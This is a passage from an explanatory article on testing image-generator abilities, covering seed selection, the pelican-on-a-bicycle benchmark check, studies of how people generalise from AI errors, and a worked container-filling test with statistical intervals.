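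These were small models and mostly artificial pictures, and Park and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis for large generators. Ordinary users also can't change a network's internal numbers. The closest they can come is to exaggerate in their prompts, like the forum poster who finally got a full wine glass through "gross overexaggeration".

An older study of hands gives an example with a full-sized generator. In *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) suspected that Stable Diffusion could draw some difficult subjects, but only from a small share of the possible starting noise. Their method, SeedSelect, searches for suitable noise using typically three to five example photographs. It generates an image, measures how far it is from the examples, adjusts the starting noise to reduce the distance, and repeats, without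 changing the network's weights.

People then compared hands from SeedSelect with hands from ordinary Stable Diffusion. They chose SeedSelect's image as the better match to the prompt 70% of the time and Stable Diffusion's 16% of the time, and otherwise rejected both. The same network could evidently produce better hands than it usually did.

This doesn't mean users would have got good hands by clicking "generate" a few more times. SeedSelect calculates its starting noise, usually over one to four minutes on a powerful graphics chip, using example photographs that give it information that isn't in the prompt. The raters also stated preferences and didn't count fingers, so we don't know how many of the hands were correct.

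Choosing among ordinary seeds helps less, but users can do it in any tool that lets them set the seed. When Li and colleagues used only seeds that had done well in earlier counting tests, Stable Diffusion 2.1's accuracy on requests for two to six objects rose from 37.5% to 43.0%.

### Why one success doesn't prove general ability

One correct image shows that a model can make that picture, but the model's success rate could still be as low as 5%, as the first table shows. The image is also weak evidence that the model can make other pictures, especially if the prompt is so famous that a developer may have trained the model on it.

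The best-studied case involves language models that draw by writing code. The programmer Simon Willison asks each major new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a picture made of drawing instructions. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025), he argues that a company that trained for this test would get caught, because he would try other animals on other vehicles and those pictures would be noticeably worse.

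Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, did a version of this check for about $80. He combined eight animals with six vehicles and ran each of the 48 prompts three times on seven models, making 1,008 pictures. A judge model rated the animal, the vehicle and the action from 1 to 5. If a company had trained for the famous prompt, its pelicans, its bicycles or its pelicans on bicycles should have scored higher than expected from the rest of its pictures.

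Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, and the famous pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. These low ranks alone prove little, because pelicans and bicycles may just be hard to draw. Castillo therefore adjusted for the difficulty of each combination and checked whether each company's pelicans, bicycles and pelicans on bicycles were unusually good. Of these 21 comparisons, only Gemini 3.5 Flash's score for bicycles passed the usual 5% threshold, and about one such result would be expected by chance (21 × 0.05 = 1.05).

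All 21 pictures of pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other combination had pictures that all faced the same way. This does not necessarily mean that the model had memorised a picture, because 81% of all the bicycle pictures and 78% of all the pelican pictures also faced right, and two other combinations reached 20 out of 21.

Willison (2026), who calls his own test "deeply unscientific", praised the study. The study found no clear sign of special training, but it could easily have missed a small effect, since the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. It also couldn't distinguish a model trained on all sorts of animals on vehicles from one that was simply good at drawing.

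Castillo's wording was also ambiguous. Some models drew the animal standing on a flat surface, which is another meaning of "plane." A user who saw only the low scores might have concluded that the models couldn't draw aircraft.

### What people conclude from an AI's mistakes

Users can't test everything, so they guess from a few results what else a model will get wrong. Researchers have studied such guesses, though mostly with systems that don't make images.

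In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate.

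The researchers then trained a program to predict when people would change their minds. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a correct one. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs in the training data that were likely to change people's minds. But the gap suggests that people learn more from failures than from successes.

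Successes can mislead people too. Participants who saw a model answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got the problem wrong. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

People may also read too much into a mistake on a task they find easy. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested this with ChatGPT 3.5 and 414 school maths problems. ChatGPT solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Participants still expected it to do worse on those, and their confidence in it fell more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

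Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar effect with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers parents saw were useless. When the chatbot had misunderstood the question in a way a person might, 49% of parents chose to receive a link to it, compared with 39% when its mistakes were stranger.

A six-fingered hand is one of these strange mistakes. Even young children know how many fingers a hand has, so people may take the extra finger as a sign that the model is bad at everything.

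The study closest to image generation supports this idea less. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by a tool that draws diagrams from written prompts. The researchers made one, three or five of the attempts fail, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

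More failures led to lower bids, which averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids slightly more than failures on complex ones (23 cents against 25), but chance could explain the difference. If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, using it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. So the bids were too low, and they fell too little as failures increased. But participants had to write their own prompts, and may have doubted their ability to do so.

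People also expect one system's failures from other systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mainly about government systems that calculate benefits or detect fraud. In one, participants read that either an algorithm or a person in Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's hours of care. They then rated how likely an algorithm or a person in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

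People who worked or had trained in technology showed the same pattern. Longoni and colleagues attribute the pattern to a belief that algorithms are more alike than people are. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants that the algorithms had little in common.

If people think about image generators in the same way, one product's failure will lower their opinion of all the others. That would often be a mistake, because some models in Cazzaniga's clock study drew every requested time and others drew none.

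### A worked test

Suppose a user believes that a chat product usually fails to fill a container to the brim. The user could test this with 40 images of containers other than the famous wine glass, as follows:

1. **Fix the wording.** Every prompt says "A photo of a [container] of [drink], filled exactly to the rim without spilling, upright on a plain table, seen from the side at eye level." Only the words in brackets change.
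2. **Vary the object.** The user lists 20 clear containers, such as a glass vase of milk, a jam jar of orange juice and a laboratory beaker of cola. A china mug wouldn't do, because it hides the level of the drink. Twenty images of the same jar would mostly show how well the model draws that jar.
3. **Add an easy control.** The user writes the same 20 prompts again with "filled halfway" in place of "filled exactly to the rim without spilling".
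4. **Set the pass rule before making any images.** A full container passes if the drink reaches the rim all the way across and nothing has spilled. A half-full one passes if the level is between a third and two-thirds of the way up. The container and drink must also be right, and doubtful images fail.
5. **Make one image per prompt, each in a new chat, and count them all.** A refusal counts as a failure of the product, with a note that no image appeared.
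6. **Record the details.** These include the product, the model name it displays, the settings and the date.
7. **Hide the requests from the scorer.** A friend sorts the shuffled images into "full", "half full" and "neither" without knowing which prompt produced which image.

The control tests whether the model's trouble is specific to filling containers to the brim. If only 8 of the 20 half-full containers pass, the model may have trouble with the containers or the wording, and the other 20 images are weak evidence of whether it can draw full ones. If 19 pass, the model can evidently draw the containers and follow an instruction about the level.

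In that case, the user can interpret the other 20 images with this table, which gives 95% Wilson intervals.

| Full containers that pass | Plausible success rate | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0–16% | It usually fails, and may or may not be able to do it |
| 5 of 20 | 11–47% | It can do it but usually fails |
| 8 of 20 | 22–61% | It can do it, but the test can't show whether it usually fails |
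| 15 of 20 | 53–89% | It usually succeeds |
| 20 of 20 | 84–100% | It usually succeeds, but could still fail one time in ten |

With five passes, the user could fairly write, "On 5 December 2026, using this wording, the product filled 5 of 20 clear containers to the rim and 19 of 20 halfway." This result supports the user's belief for containers like these, but it doesn't explain the failures or show what another wording would do. If none had passed, the user would need to try other wordings, and perhaps attach a sketch, before suggesting that the model can't do it.

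The user can run the same 40 prompts again when a new version arrives. If the number of full containers that pass rises from 5 to 8, chance could easily explain the increase. At least 13 would have to pass for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.
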